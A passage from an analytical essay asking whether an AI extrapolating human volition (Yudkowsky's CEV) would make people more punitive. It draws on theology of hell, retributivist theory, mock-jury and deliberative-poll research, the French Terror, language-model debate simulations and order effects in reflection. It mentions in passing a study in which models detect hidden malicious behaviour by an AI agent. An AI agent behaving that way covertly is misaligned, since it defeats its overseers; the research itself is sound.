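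Few people now share Edwards's assumption about rank. Effingham points out that we punish attacks on presidents more severely than attacks on other citizens mainly to deter attacks that could damage democracy, and nobody can endanger God in that way. He thinks the argument is stronger if it relies on the victim's character. Stealing £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers at weekends seems to deserve more punishment than stealing it from a corrupt politician. If desert rises with the victim's goodness, and God is infinitely good, an offence against God might deserve infinite punishment. Effingham nevertheless finds a serious objection to this version. He concludes that it answers the charge that hell is logically incompatible with a just God, but not the weaker charge that hell is evidence against one.

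Another reply is that perfect goodness need not be infinite. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?*, asks why a being who always acts rightly should have infinite dignity rather than twice the dignity of someone who acts rightly half the time. If God had only twice that person's dignity, a sin against God might deserve only twice the punishment of a sin against that person.

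Aquinas accepts only part of the claim that an offence grows with the greatness of its victim, which appears as an objection in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition). He holds that sin is infinite in so far as it turns away from God, and the matching punishment is the loss of God, which is an infinite loss. Sin also turns towards some finite thing, such as money, and for this the sinner suffers pain that is finite in degree. How long the punishment lasts depends on how long the damage done by the sin lasts, not on the size of the sin. Some sins destroy the love that joins a person to God, and without that love he cannot repair the damage, just as someone who has lost the power of sight cannot restore it, so the punishment for these sins is everlasting.

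The Supplement is less consistent. It gives God's infinity as one reason for endless punishment, which must be infinite in length because no creature could bear infinitely intense pain. Yet in a reply on the same page, it denies that punishment should match the dignity of the one offended, because every sin would then deserve infinitely intense punishment. This limit looks like a response to a conclusion that went too far.

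A person who doesn't believe in God can't use Edwards's fourth premise, but could replace it. People sometimes say that every human life has infinite worth. If they also think a crime is as bad as the worth it destroys, their view implies that one murder deserves infinite punishment. Most of them probably mean only that nobody should put a price on a life, but an idealized version of them would have to decide what they meant.

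### People who never stop sinning

A different argument starts from the premise that each sin is finite. Reasonable Faith's *Do the damned in hell accrue further punishment*, from the website of the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, argues that nobody commits infinitely many sins on earth, but a person in hell could keep sinning forever. If each new sin adds to the sentence, the sentence never ends. *Eternally incorrigible* (Himma, 2003) notes that this argument concedes that earthly sins alone would not justify an eternity in hell.

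The argument for infinite punishment depends on the factual premise that the damned never stop sinning, and also on how fast they sin. Suppose the leader from Daniel's example arrives with a sentence of 800 million years, and each year of hating God adds another six months. He finishes serving the sentence and its additions after 1.6 billion years, and from then on his new sins keep him in hell only half the time. He has to earn at least a year of punishment every year for his time in hell to be unbroken. A critic can also ask how much blame he deserves for hating whoever is tormenting him. If the punishment produces the hatred, the punisher seems partly responsible for the extra sentence.

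Aquinas used an older version, from Gregory the Great, which is based on what sinners want instead of what they go on to do. According to Gregory, the wicked stop sinning only because they die, and would have liked to live forever so that they could sin forever. The Supplement considers a sinner who had planned to reform later. One answer it reports compares him to a man who throws himself into a pit he can't climb out of, and so can be said to want to stay there. This answer seems weak, because the man may be reckless about getting stuck without wanting to stay.

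Unlike the argument from God's dignity, the continuing-sin argument doesn't require an infinite victim, so it transfers more easily to secular punishment. If Fred wants Steve to suffer until Steve repents, and Steve never does, the punishment lasts for as long as something keeps Steve alive. But on this view, the punishment should eventually end if Steve changes.

### Excuses and mercy

Excuses normally reduce what a person deserves. If the leader was only half responsible, he deserves 400 million years under Daniel's rule. But half of an infinite penalty is still infinite, so a partial excuse doesn't reduce the penalty for offending an infinite being. Edwards relied on this when some of his opponents argued that people born with a corrupt nature can't help sinning. He replied that if they were at fault at all, their fault was infinite.

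A complete excuse would still rule out punishment, and ignorance might be one. As Effingham says, it would be unreasonable to punish isolated tribespeople for disobeying commands they had never heard of. He answers that people can be culpable for harming witnesses they don't know about, like a man who urinates on a church wall without noticing a busload of nuns watching him. On this view, anyone who knowingly does wrong also wrongs God, who sees it. Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, raises a harder problem for followers of Augustine, who taught that God gives some people a grace that is sure to save them and withholds it from others. Harris argues that anyone who accepts this can't justify hell by appealing either to justice or to the freedom of the damned.

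Infinite penalties also make it hard to punish worse offenders more severely. Rethinking Hell's *Evangelical Conditionalism and Degrees of Punishment In Hell* (2020) compares a mass murderer who kills himself to avoid capture with a friendly class clown who dies in a car crash. If one sin deserves infinite punishment, they face much the same fate. The Supplement's solution is to make their punishments equally long but different in intensity. The murderer would then be worse off at every moment, though both would suffer forever.

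Bentham's Bulldog adds that if people deserve infinite suffering, no amount is too much. On that view, God could double their pain every millisecond and still be lenient, and the inventor of anaesthetics did something terrible by preventing suffering that patients deserved. A defender could reply that only God has the right to punish sins against God. People would then have no right to inflict the suffering themselves, but if deserved suffering is good, they would still have to regard it as good when it happened.

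Some theologians allowed for mercy without giving up the idea of a debt. For Anselm, God's mercy consists in offering his own Son as payment. According to the Supplement, the damned suffer less than they deserve but never go free. It also considers the objection that the saints, who pray for their enemies while alive, will pray for the damned in heaven, where their love will be more perfect. This is very close to Yudkowsky's hope that better people would be kinder. The Supplement replies that the saints pray for their enemies only because those enemies might still convert, and that they stop in heaven because they know the damned cannot. On this account, becoming better would have made the saints more merciful, but knowing more prevents it. They even rejoice at the punishment, because they see God's justice in it and realize what they have escaped.

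### Where the theologians disagreed

Other systematic thinkers concluded that nobody suffers forever. In the third century, Origen taught that God would eventually save even the demons. The Supplement rejects this partly because of scripture and partly for consistency, since if the misery of the wicked could end, so could the happiness of the good.

Modern universalists, who think that everyone will be saved, often argue from what people would choose. Shields (2025), in *On the coherence of desiring life apart from god*, reconstructs one such argument by the philosopher Thomas Talbott. It would be irrational for anyone who fully understands what rejecting God means to do so, and God can go on teaching anyone who doesn't understand. Keith Ward similarly expects rational creatures to accept God if they have enough time and experience. Talbott and Ward both predict how people would change if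 they knew more and thought for longer, much as CEV's supporters do.

Shields replies that a person's reason can decay. He draws on Michael Murray's idea that people's habits can become completely fixed, and on a novel by Charles Williams in which a historian chooses to envy a rival's knighthood instead of sharing the rival's pleasure. The historian makes similar choices until he can no longer want anything better. Shields defends only the claim that someone could genuinely want an eternity without God, and a novel is poor evidence that anyone would. But his objection also matters for extrapolation, because more time helps only if people use it well.

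Annihilationists hold that the damned eventually cease to exist. The Supplement considers a version of this view in which sinners deserve to lose their existence, along with God's other gifts, because they were ungrateful. It answers that someone has to exist to deserve anything, so a sinner can't deserve to lose existence. Aquinas adds that destroying the sinner would cut short the perpetual punishment that justice requires. An annihilationist who thinks justice requires only a finite amount of suffering has no reason to accept this, and can believe firmly in desert while expecting the punishment to end.

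Neither group was obviously less careful. They disagreed about whether the damned can change, whether punishment has to cure the person who suffers it, and how to read the Bible. Scripture may have mattered most. The *Summa* quotes Christ's words about "everlasting punishment" before it gives its own reasons, and Bentham's Bulldog suspects that practically no non-religious person has ever thought anyone deserves eternal hell. If so, many of these arguments were attempts to justify a conclusion their proponents already accepted. The number of theologians on each side is also a poor guide to where free reflection leads, because the Church had condemned Origen's view, which presumably discouraged others from defending it. The history shows that clever people who care about consistency can come to wish for endless punishment and regard it as just, but it gives us little idea how often extrapolation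 would produce that wish.

### Where retributivists stop

Modern retributivists rarely want anything like this. Most of them accept that nobody should suffer more than they deserve, but that rule doesn't limit how much a person can deserve, so they need some other way to keep penalties down.

One way to avoid unlimited punishment is to say that desert only ranks crimes. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch distinguished ordinal proportionality, which concerns how punishments compare with one another, from cardinal proportionality, which concerns how severe they should be in absolute terms. A scale that runs from a small fine to thirty years in prison can put every crime in the right order, but it is difficult to decide how far apart to place them. If a leader responsible for 20 million murders gets the maximum of thirty years, and punishment rises in proportion to the number of victims, then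 someone who commits one murder should get about 47 seconds. To punish a single murder seriously and still keep the maximum, a retributivist has to let millions of further victims add very little to the sentence. The ranking allows this, but it doesn't require the maximum to be thirty years rather than thirty million.

Another way to limit punishment is to appeal to the offender's dignity. Kant wanted murderers to be executed but insisted that their executioners not degrade them. This limit fits some forms of retributivism fairly well. If people deserve punishment because they are responsible persons, whoever punishes them must still treat them as persons. But this rules out torture more clearly than it rules out a very long sentence. To limit duration, Daniel would need a further belief, such as that it is degrading to imprison someone with no hope of release. The European Court of Human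 Rights took a similar view in *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), when it held that life prisoners must have some prospect of release and a chance to have their sentences reviewed.

A retributivist can also doubt his own sense of what is fitting. *The Evolution of Retribution* argues that people evolved retributive feelings because retaliation deterred others from harming them, so the feelings are poor evidence that punishment has value apart from its effects. Someone who rejects that conclusion might still trust his feelings about a burglar more than those about a sentence of 800 million years. His uncertainty would give him a reason to stop early, but extrapolation is supposed to reduce uncertainty, so it might remove that reason.

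Retributivists can more easily accept a limit on punishment if they believe there is a duty to punish but don't believe that deserved suffering is good. The duty might require only what a human court can reasonably do, so a society that has imprisoned the leader until his death may have fulfilled it.

Many people have never had to decide which of the limits they set on punishment come from their idea of desert and which only reflect the fact that people die. Someone who supports life imprisonment for murder may believe that murderers deserve about forty years in prison, or that they deserve to stay there for as long as they exist. Both beliefs support the same sentence if prisoners die at eighty. If prisoners could live for a million years, the first belief would justify releasing them after about forty years, and the second would justify never releasing them.

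## Does reflecting in groups make people more punitive?

So far Daniel has been reflecting alone on what people deserve. Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" adds the influence of other people, which he hoped would make us nicer. He also let the extrapolation leave out some "memetic dynamics" (ways that ideas spread from person to person) if people's extrapolated wish was to exclude them. His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

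The AI would therefore need to know which conversations people want to be shaped by. Television is an easy case, because many viewers already wish they watched less of it. A harder case is a group of parents of murdered children who meet once a month, and go home each time more determined that the killers should die in prison. An outsider might think the meetings feed their anger. The parents might think nobody else still takes their children's deaths seriously, and want the AI to include the meetings when it extrapolates their values.

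### Mock juries and the severity shift

The best-known evidence that discussion makes people harsher comes from American civil law, where juries can award punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. For *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) formed more than 500 mock juries of six from more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each person considered a personal-injury case and privately recorded how severely to punish the defendant. The six then had to agree on a joint answer. The researchers collected answers as ratings from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment) and as sums in dollars.

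Discussion made juries' ratings more extreme. The joint rating was usually higher than the members' median when their own ratings were high, and usually lower when their ratings were low. Dollar awards, by contrast, mainly rose, with juries systematically awarding more than their median member had wanted. The researchers called this a severity shift. In 27% of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen beforehand.

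Part of the rise in dollars may come from jurors averaging their figures. If six jurors want $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $5 million, their median is $200,000, but averaging would produce an award of $1 million, even though nobody thinks worse of the defendant than before. But averaging can't explain the juries that matched or exceeded their harshest member. It can't easily explain the ratings either, because on a scale that stops at 8, the outliers in a severe group are mostly below the rest, so averaging would tend to pull the group's rating down.

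Sunstein and colleagues also found that discussion made dollar awards more erratic, although one might have hoped that six people would be more predictable than one. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is an increase in spread.

An extrapolated wish about how long someone should suffer is more like a dollar award than a rating, because neither years nor dollars have a maximum. But the comparison is loose, because defendants in such cases are often companies, which can't suffer, and some jurors may have wanted only to deter other companies. The study is evidence about punitiveness in general and doesn't isolate the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

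### Why discussion moves groups

Psychologists call the movement in the ratings group polarization. After discussion, a group's view tends to become more extreme in the direction its members already leaned. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a Colorado example in which liberals who discussed three political issues with other liberals moved further left, and conservatives who talked with other conservatives moved further right.

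One explanation is that the arguments are one-sided. If five of six jurors lean towards a heavy penalty, most of the reasons they bring will favour one. A juror who arrived with two reasons to punish might hear six more, and only one reason for restraint. She responds sensibly to the reasons she hears, but they are a biased sample of those people could give.

An idealized discussion should remove most of this effect, because people who already knew every argument would learn no new ones by talking. The effect would return if the AI used only the arguments that these particular people would think of. If the complete set of arguments does favour severity, any remaining shift towards it is learning, which extrapolation is supposed to include.

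Another explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as holding the admirable view a little more strongly than others do. A juror who thinks of himself as tough on negligent companies discovers that three other jurors are tougher, so he favors a harsher punishment to keep seeing himself that way. Many people would be embarrassed to learn that they had changed their minds for this reason, and Yudkowsky's third improvement would then remove the influence. But people may welcome other influence of this kind. An apprentice who sees that her teacher never excuses shoddy work may gladly raise her own standards. Similarly, someone who looks up to a stern grandfather could want his example to make them stricter about punishment.

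Agreement can also make people more confident, and therefore more extreme. Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) found that people's opinions became more extreme when they learned that others shared them. A person who hears five strangers agree with her has some evidence that she is right, if they formed their views independently. People who grew up together haven't formed their views independently, so an idealized person should give their agreement less weight. Otherwise, her wish to punish will become firmer than her reasons justify.

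None of these explanations accounts for the dollar awards, which rose even though the ratings moved in both directions. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants $5 million can say that a smaller award would hardly affect the company, while one who wants $200,000 has to explain why the injury isn't worth more and may seem not to care about the victim.

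It is harder to say whether idealization would remove this advantage. If the advantage depends on jurors not considering what the company can afford, more thought should weaken it. If it comes from a sincere feeling that it insults the victim to ask for less, it could survive any amount of thought. Daniel would have the same trouble arguing that later victims of a mass murderer should add almost nothing to the sentence.

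### How far would repeated discussion go?

Mock jurors discuss a case once, but people who grow up together discuss the same things for decades, so small shifts in their views could add up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a group's view lies on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (the maximum punishment), and that each round of discussion moves it 20% further from the midpoint of 4. A group that starts at 5 is at about 6.1 after four rounds and 7.6 after seven, and it reaches 8 in the eighth. A group that starts at 3 reaches 0 in the same round, so two groups that began only two points apart end up at opposite ends of the scale.

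No study shows the shift repeating in this way, and there are reasons to expect it to slow down. Once everybody has heard the one-sided arguments, no new ones are left to push the group further. If each round's push were half the previous one, starting from 20%, the group at 5 would level off just below 5.5. Social comparison could keep shifting the group for longer, because people are trying to surpass a view that moves as they do.

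The result also depends on who talks to whom. If the AI merged the two groups before they began talking, the combined group would start at 4 and, on these assumptions, stay there. Yudkowsky's phrase "farther together" could mean that people grow up with their present friends or with a random selection of humanity.

### Criminal juries and leniency

Mock juries in criminal cases often become more lenient during deliberation. In a meta-analysis, *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988) found that jurors who favour acquittal have more influence than an equally large group who favour conviction. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) report in *Explaining Jury Verdicts* that, in mock-jury research, when at least two-thirds of a jury agree at the start, they usually get the verdict they want, whether that is conviction or acquittal. Juries without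 such a majority generally acquit or fail to reach a verdict.

The standard of proof is the most likely reason that evenly divided juries lean towards acquittal. A criminal jury should convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, so acquittal is easier to argue for, because a single reasonable doubt is enough. MacCoun and Kerr tested this by giving some mock jurors the reasonable-doubt standard and others the civil standard, under which the more probable side wins. Evenly divided groups leaned towards acquittal under the reasonable-doubt standard but not under the civil one.

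It is less clear that real juries behave this way. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, note that a few studies of real juries found either no such leniency or an advantage for the side favouring conviction. They also identify a possible bias in how those studies coded their data, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Even if the leniency is real, much of it might not survive extrapolation. Jurors' doubts are usually about whether the defendant did it, or meant to. An AI that had extrapolated people who "knew more" would have settled most such questions, so nobody could argue that Steve should be spared because he might be innocent. The rule that the side wanting punishment must prove its case would still carry over. Idealized people could apply that rule to moral questions, and refuse to make anyone suffer while they had a reasonable doubt that anyone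 deserves to. Few people hold such a principle now, though people who worry about punishing the innocent already accept something close to it. Retributivists could reply that letting a murderer escape what he deserves is also a wrong, and ask why only the side wanting punishment has to prove its case.

### A weekend in Manchester

The strongest evidence that group reflection makes people less punitive comes from an event that resembled Yudkowsky's extrapolation in several ways. In April 1994, 301 people met in Manchester to discuss crime at the first deliberative poll. According to *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, such a poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had more information and considered the issues more earnestly. The participants came from a random sample of 869 people whom researchers had already interviewed, and they closely resembled those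 who didn't attend.

They first received a booklet with arguments for and against the main proposals. Over the weekend they spent about five and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators, and another five questioning experts and politicians from the three main parties. Then they filled in the same questionnaire again. On 12 of the 16 questions about punishment, the average answer changed by more than chance would explain, and in every case it became less punitive. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most punitive answer.

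| Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Punish criminals rather than reform them | 3.29 | 2.97 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Make life sentences last for life | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

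Luskin and colleagues suspect that many participants had learned that prison is expensive and absorbed the arguments that it may not work. The proportion who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* reported that the proportion who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

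That explanation fits the three rows that barely changed, where people may care more about what offenders deserve than about whether prison works. The division isn't exact, since support for giving every murderer a life sentence also fell. About 42% of participants changed their answer on the death penalty, but their changes cancelled out.

The researchers also looked for group polarization. They combined most of the punishment questions into an index from 0 to 1, on which the average fell from about 0.60 to 0.54. Since the participants began on the punitive side of the midpoint, polarization should have made the groups harsher. Only two of the twenty groups moved further from the midpoint in the direction they already leaned. When measured from the average participant instead, 12 of the 20 groups moved away from the average, close to the half expected by chance.

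Group members didn't simply conform to one another, either. According to the article's table, differences of opinion about punishment narrowed in only a quarter of the groups. The article's text contradicts this by describing punishment as the issue on which opinions narrowed most uniformly, but differences among all the participants grew, so the table is probably right. Participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end also softened more than those who answered none correctly, by about 0.075 on the index. That difference is slightly larger than the average fall, and suggests that learning caused some of the softening.

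The poll had no control group, so some of the change could have come from news that participants saw between the first interview and the weekend. It also didn't test the booklet, the experts and the conversations separately. Each may have contributed to the softening, or reading the booklet at home might have been enough.

### Which kind of discussion?

The Manchester groups differed from the damages juries in many ways. In Manchester, balanced materials and opposing experts corrected the one-sided pool of arguments, and moderators made sure participants heard competing arguments. The organizers assigned people to groups at random, so they met a wider range of views than they would at home. Participants gave their final answers privately, whereas the mock jurors had to agree on a verdict. Participants were also choosing a policy on crime, where results obviously matter, while the jurors were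 judging one defendant and one injury.

No experiment has separated these differences, so nobody knows which matters most. *The Empty Chair* cites recent work in which well-structured discussion made even like-minded groups less polarized. If that holds up, good structure may make up for a lack of variety in a group's views. Choosing members at random also doesn't guarantee balance on a question where nearly everybody leans the same way, such as what a man who tortured a child deserves.

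A defender of CEV could reasonably say that idealized people would talk more like the Manchester groups than like the juries, since they would know the facts and wouldn't need to agree. But Luskin and colleagues point out that in ordinary life people talk mostly with others very like themselves, so an AI that predicted how people would really grow up together would predict many such conversations. If it assigned them to mixed groups with a moderator instead, it would be predicting a different society, and would need to show that people want their wishes extrapolated that way. Many probably do, because they think they ought to hear the other side, but a sect that avoids outsiders on principle does not.

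### Competing to be severe

In a purity spiral, members of a group compete to prove their commitment, and anyone who is lenient comes under suspicion. Unlike ordinary polarization, this doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. A member who privately thinks a penalty is too harsh may still demand a harsher one, because anyone who asks for less could be accused next. If everybody tries to be slightly more severe than average, the average keeps rising, even when nobody has new arguments for severity.

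The French Revolution is a plausible historical case of group reflection making people more punitive. In March 1793 the National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, created a Revolutionary Tribunal with Georges Danton's support. In September the Law of Suspects let local committees arrest people whose words or associations suggested they were enemies of liberty. Danton and his allies then began to call for clemency, which opponents treated as a sign of treachery. The tribunal condemned him in April 1794. In June a new law denied defendants counsel and limited the verdicts to acquittal or death. The tribunal sent about 1,250 people to the guillotine in the fifteen months before that law and nearly 1,400 in the seven weeks after it.

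Punishment grew in both severity and scope, as people who wanted to punish less came to be at risk themselves. But competition among revolutionaries explains only part of this. France was fighting foreign armies and rebels at home, and the government moved many provincial trials to Paris in 1794, which raised the count there. Leading politicians also used the tribunal to get rid of rivals. Demanding more executions did not protect Jacques Hébert, whom the tribunal condemned in March 1794.

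CEV has a fairly good defence against this mechanism. The AI is supposed to examine people's minds, as it does with Fred, so it could discover that a deputy who votes for death is terrified and would rather vote for mercy. Without the fear, he would stop demanding severity. The defence fails for anyone who has come to believe what he used to say out of fear, and it fails more completely for his children, who may never have heard a respectable person argue for mercy.

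Real purity spirals can also end because of the damage they do. In July 1794, deputies who feared that they were next overthrew Maximilien Robespierre, the Terror's most prominent defender, and executions soon fell sharply. People whose discussions take place only in an AI's predictions would face no such danger unless the AI predicted it too. If the AI left out the danger as not worth extrapolating, but included the admiration that severe members won from the others, the predicted members could keep competing to be severe without the fear that helped end the Terror.

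### Discussion among language models

An AI could predict a conversation by simulating the people in it. Researchers already use language models to simulate debates between different people, but hardly any of this work concerns how much punishment someone deserves. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studied how simulated jurors respond to a defendant's emotional appeal and found that their early impressions tended to persist, but it did not simulate the jurors' deliberation.

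Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, simulated deliberation by giving twelve language-model agents the personalities of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the others to acquit a murder defendant. In 17 of 18 runs, the jury failed to reach a verdict. Juries played by OpenAI's GPT-4o changed an average of one vote per run. Juries played by Meta's Llama 4 Scout changed between two and six, with the most changes when Ersoz instructed the jurors to be open-minded. The study is exploratory, with few runs and models that are no longer among the strongest. Still, if one sentence of instructions can triple the number of changed votes, whoever writes the instructions can greatly influence what the simulated people come to want.

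Some studies do find polarization. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that AI agents moved towards extreme positions when they heard mostly from agents who agreed with them. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), other researchers have seen polarization emerge in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves, but a 2024 experiment found that networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers biased the agents towards evidence for what they already believed.

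However, more discussion does not always bring more polarization. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation based on research into group polarization. They added behavioural rules that might cause polarization, such as a sentence in each agent's profile describing how it responds to others. Some rules led the agents to discuss more without making the group's opinion more extreme.

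There is also some evidence about whether shifts repeat. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of agents through eleven turns of debate on questions with correct answers. Depending on the model, between 70% and 90% of groups never changed an answer after the first turn. Groups that began split two to one settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. These agents influenced one another quickly and then stopped, whereas opinions in the illustration above shift steadily for eight rounds. Opinions about desert could keep moving for longer because such questions have no agreed answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

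Simulated people may also be too similar. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had models discuss four kinds of problem, including forecasting sports results and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate, but it didn't help groups made up of copies of a single model. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that agents that share a bias and tend to conform can get stuck in a biased consensus, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely. If one model played every member of a village, a slight leaning towards severity in the model could be mistaken for an agreement the villagers had reached.

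The closest study to the moral question is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025). Six models rated dilemmas such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, groups rated the harm as more acceptable, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times as great as when a model answered alone.

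Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in groups give more weight to consequences, whereas some of the models gave less weight to moral rules and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. These differences could matter for punishment, because a group that cares more about consequences has less reason to make someone suffer when the suffering does no good. If a group has only become less attached to the rule against harming people, it might punish more and might no longer object to punishing the innocent.

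## Does the order of the steps change the result?

Yudkowsky lists four improvements, which an AI could make in many different orders, and the order may change the resulting wish. For example, someone who learns why people become criminals before working out what he thinks they deserve may reach a different view than if he had settled his principles first.

This is an example of path dependence. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) cites the political scientist Paul Pierson, who uses the term for early events that select one of several possible equilibria. For a moral view, an equilibrium is a position that further reflection doesn't change.

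### A model with two steps

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how this could happen to a wish to punish. Let D be the strength of the wish, from 0 to 10. The person goes through each of two improvements once.

- Information about the causes of crime halves D. It has no effect if the wish has already become a principle, because someone who holds the principle regards those causes as irrelevant to guilt.
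- The demand for consistency makes the person settle the matter. If D is 5 or more, the wish becomes a principle with a strength of 10. If D is lower, the person gives up the wish, and D falls to 0.

Someone who starts at 6 drops to 3 if they get the information first, and consistency then takes them to 0. If consistency comes first, they go up to 10 and the information no longer affects them.

| Starting strength | Information first | Consistency first |
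|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 → 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 → 0 |
| 6 | 6 → 3 → 0 | 6 → 10 → 10 |
| 8 | 8 → 4 → 0 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| 10 | 10 → 5 → 10 | 10 → 10 → 10 |

Daniel, whose mother lost her savings to a swindler, could be the person at 6. Suppose he reads in the court file that the swindler was fourteen when his uncle recruited him. If Daniel reads this while he is merely angry, some of the anger goes, and too little is left to build a principle on when he later sorts out his judgements. If he has already concluded that anyone who willingly does harm deserves to suffer, he learns only how the man became willing, which doesn't change his conclusion. In both cases Daniel learns the same facts and does the same kind of thinking, but in a different order.

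### What makes the order matter

In this model the order matters only for people who start between 5 and just under 10. The lower limit is the threshold at which a wish becomes a principle. The upper limit depends on how much the information reduces D. Here it halves D, so only someone who starts at 10 still has 5 left afterwards. If it reduced D by a tenth, the order would matter only between 5 and about 5.6, while a reduction of nine-tenths would make it matter for everyone from 5 upwards, including the person at 10. The experiments on free will suggest that a short lesson about the causes of behaviour has little effect, so its timing probably matters little too. An idealized person would absorb far more information, so the timing would matter more.

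The assumption that information can't weaken a principle makes the early difference permanent. Suppose information halved principles as well. Someone who started at 6 and went through consistency first would then end at 5, still different from 0. But a second batch of information would take him down to 2.5, and the next attempt at consistency would take him to 0.

This immunity is the most doubtful part of the model. The tests of Justice Marshall's prediction gave mixed results on whether retributivists resist information more than other people do. Some facts would change even a firm retributivist's mind. If Daniel learned that the police had arrested the wrong man, his own principle would require him to let the man go.

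The order would not matter if each step only multiplied the wish to punish by a fixed amount. If consistency raised every wish by half and created no principles, and another step cut every wish in half, a person at 6 would go to 9 and then 4.5, or to 3 and then 4.5. The order matters when a step forces people to settle a question, or when it stops a later step from working.

Alternating between small amounts of information and checks for consistency favours one of the two results, though it might seem fairer. Suppose the AI splits the information into ten equal doses, which together would halve D, and checks for consistency after each. The first dose lowers the person at 6 only to 5.6, so the first check turns the wish into a principle. On this schedule, everyone who starts above about 5.4 ends at 10. To end at 0, they would have to learn more before the first check.

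### Order in Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky recognized that the order of evaluation, meaning which questions the AI answers first, could be a problem, but he writes that it "can iterate into a steady state." His example is wisdom. The AI can't ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what would count as wiser. It can ask which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It can then ask that slightly wiser version of you for a second definition, and repeat this until the answers stop changing, while tracking how far it has moved from the original you.

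However, there may be more than one steady state. In the model, 0 and 10 are both steady because neither information nor consistency moves anyone who has reached them. Repeating the steps would leave unchanged whichever result the first step led to.

Yudkowsky accepts something similar for CEV as a whole. Starting from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards, or to much the same place. He suggests that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stands out as best. If several remained, each best by its own criterion, his response is "okay. Whatever", provided that we end up somewhere nice to live. That is easy to accept if the end points differ in their music or architecture, but harder if one of them contains people who will suffer for centuries and the people who reached it consider that just.

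His more careful reply is that divergence counts as spread. Where humanity's future course isn't predictable, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. An AI that computed both orders for Daniel would get 0 and 10, and should conclude that Daniel has no settled wish for it to act on. This is a good answer as long as the AI computes both orders. If it always gave the information first, it would find a predictable 0 and no spread.

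Yudkowsky does speak of "figuring it both ways", but he also says he would not object to a rule under which the AI tries a second order of evaluation only if the first fails. The AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without meeting objections from their more distant ones, and gives up if neither order achieves this. So if the first order produces agreement, the AI never tries the second, which might have produced the opposite result.

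The rule also tests only for agreement, which can favour one order over another. Suppose people start out spread evenly along the scale from 0 to 10. Applying information first takes nearly all of them to 0, while applying consistency first leaves them split in half, so an AI looking for agreement would choose the first order. If the information instead described what murderers did, and doubled D rather than halving it, applying it first would take three-quarters of people to 10, while applying consistency first would still split them in half. The AI would again choose the first order, but this time the result would be more severe.

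Part of the order is already fixed, since the AI checks which desires Fred wanted included before it works out his volition. If it consults Fred as he is today, and he regards pity as a weakness, it will remove his pity before he has learned anything that might have made him value it.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

No experiment has varied the order of Yudkowsky's improvements. The nearest evidence comes from studies that vary the order in which people consider moral cases. Philosophers are useful subjects for these studies because they already know the cases well and have thought about them for years. For the same reason, some people have argued that unstable judgements among the general public are weak evidence about trained philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence.

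In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this defence and found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in two comparison groups. Some of their cases concerned moral luck, which bears directly on punishment. Participants judged, for example, whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who drives just as badly and hits nobody. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

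Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, the person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, he pushes a hiker in front of it. A third version, Drop, replaces the push with a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

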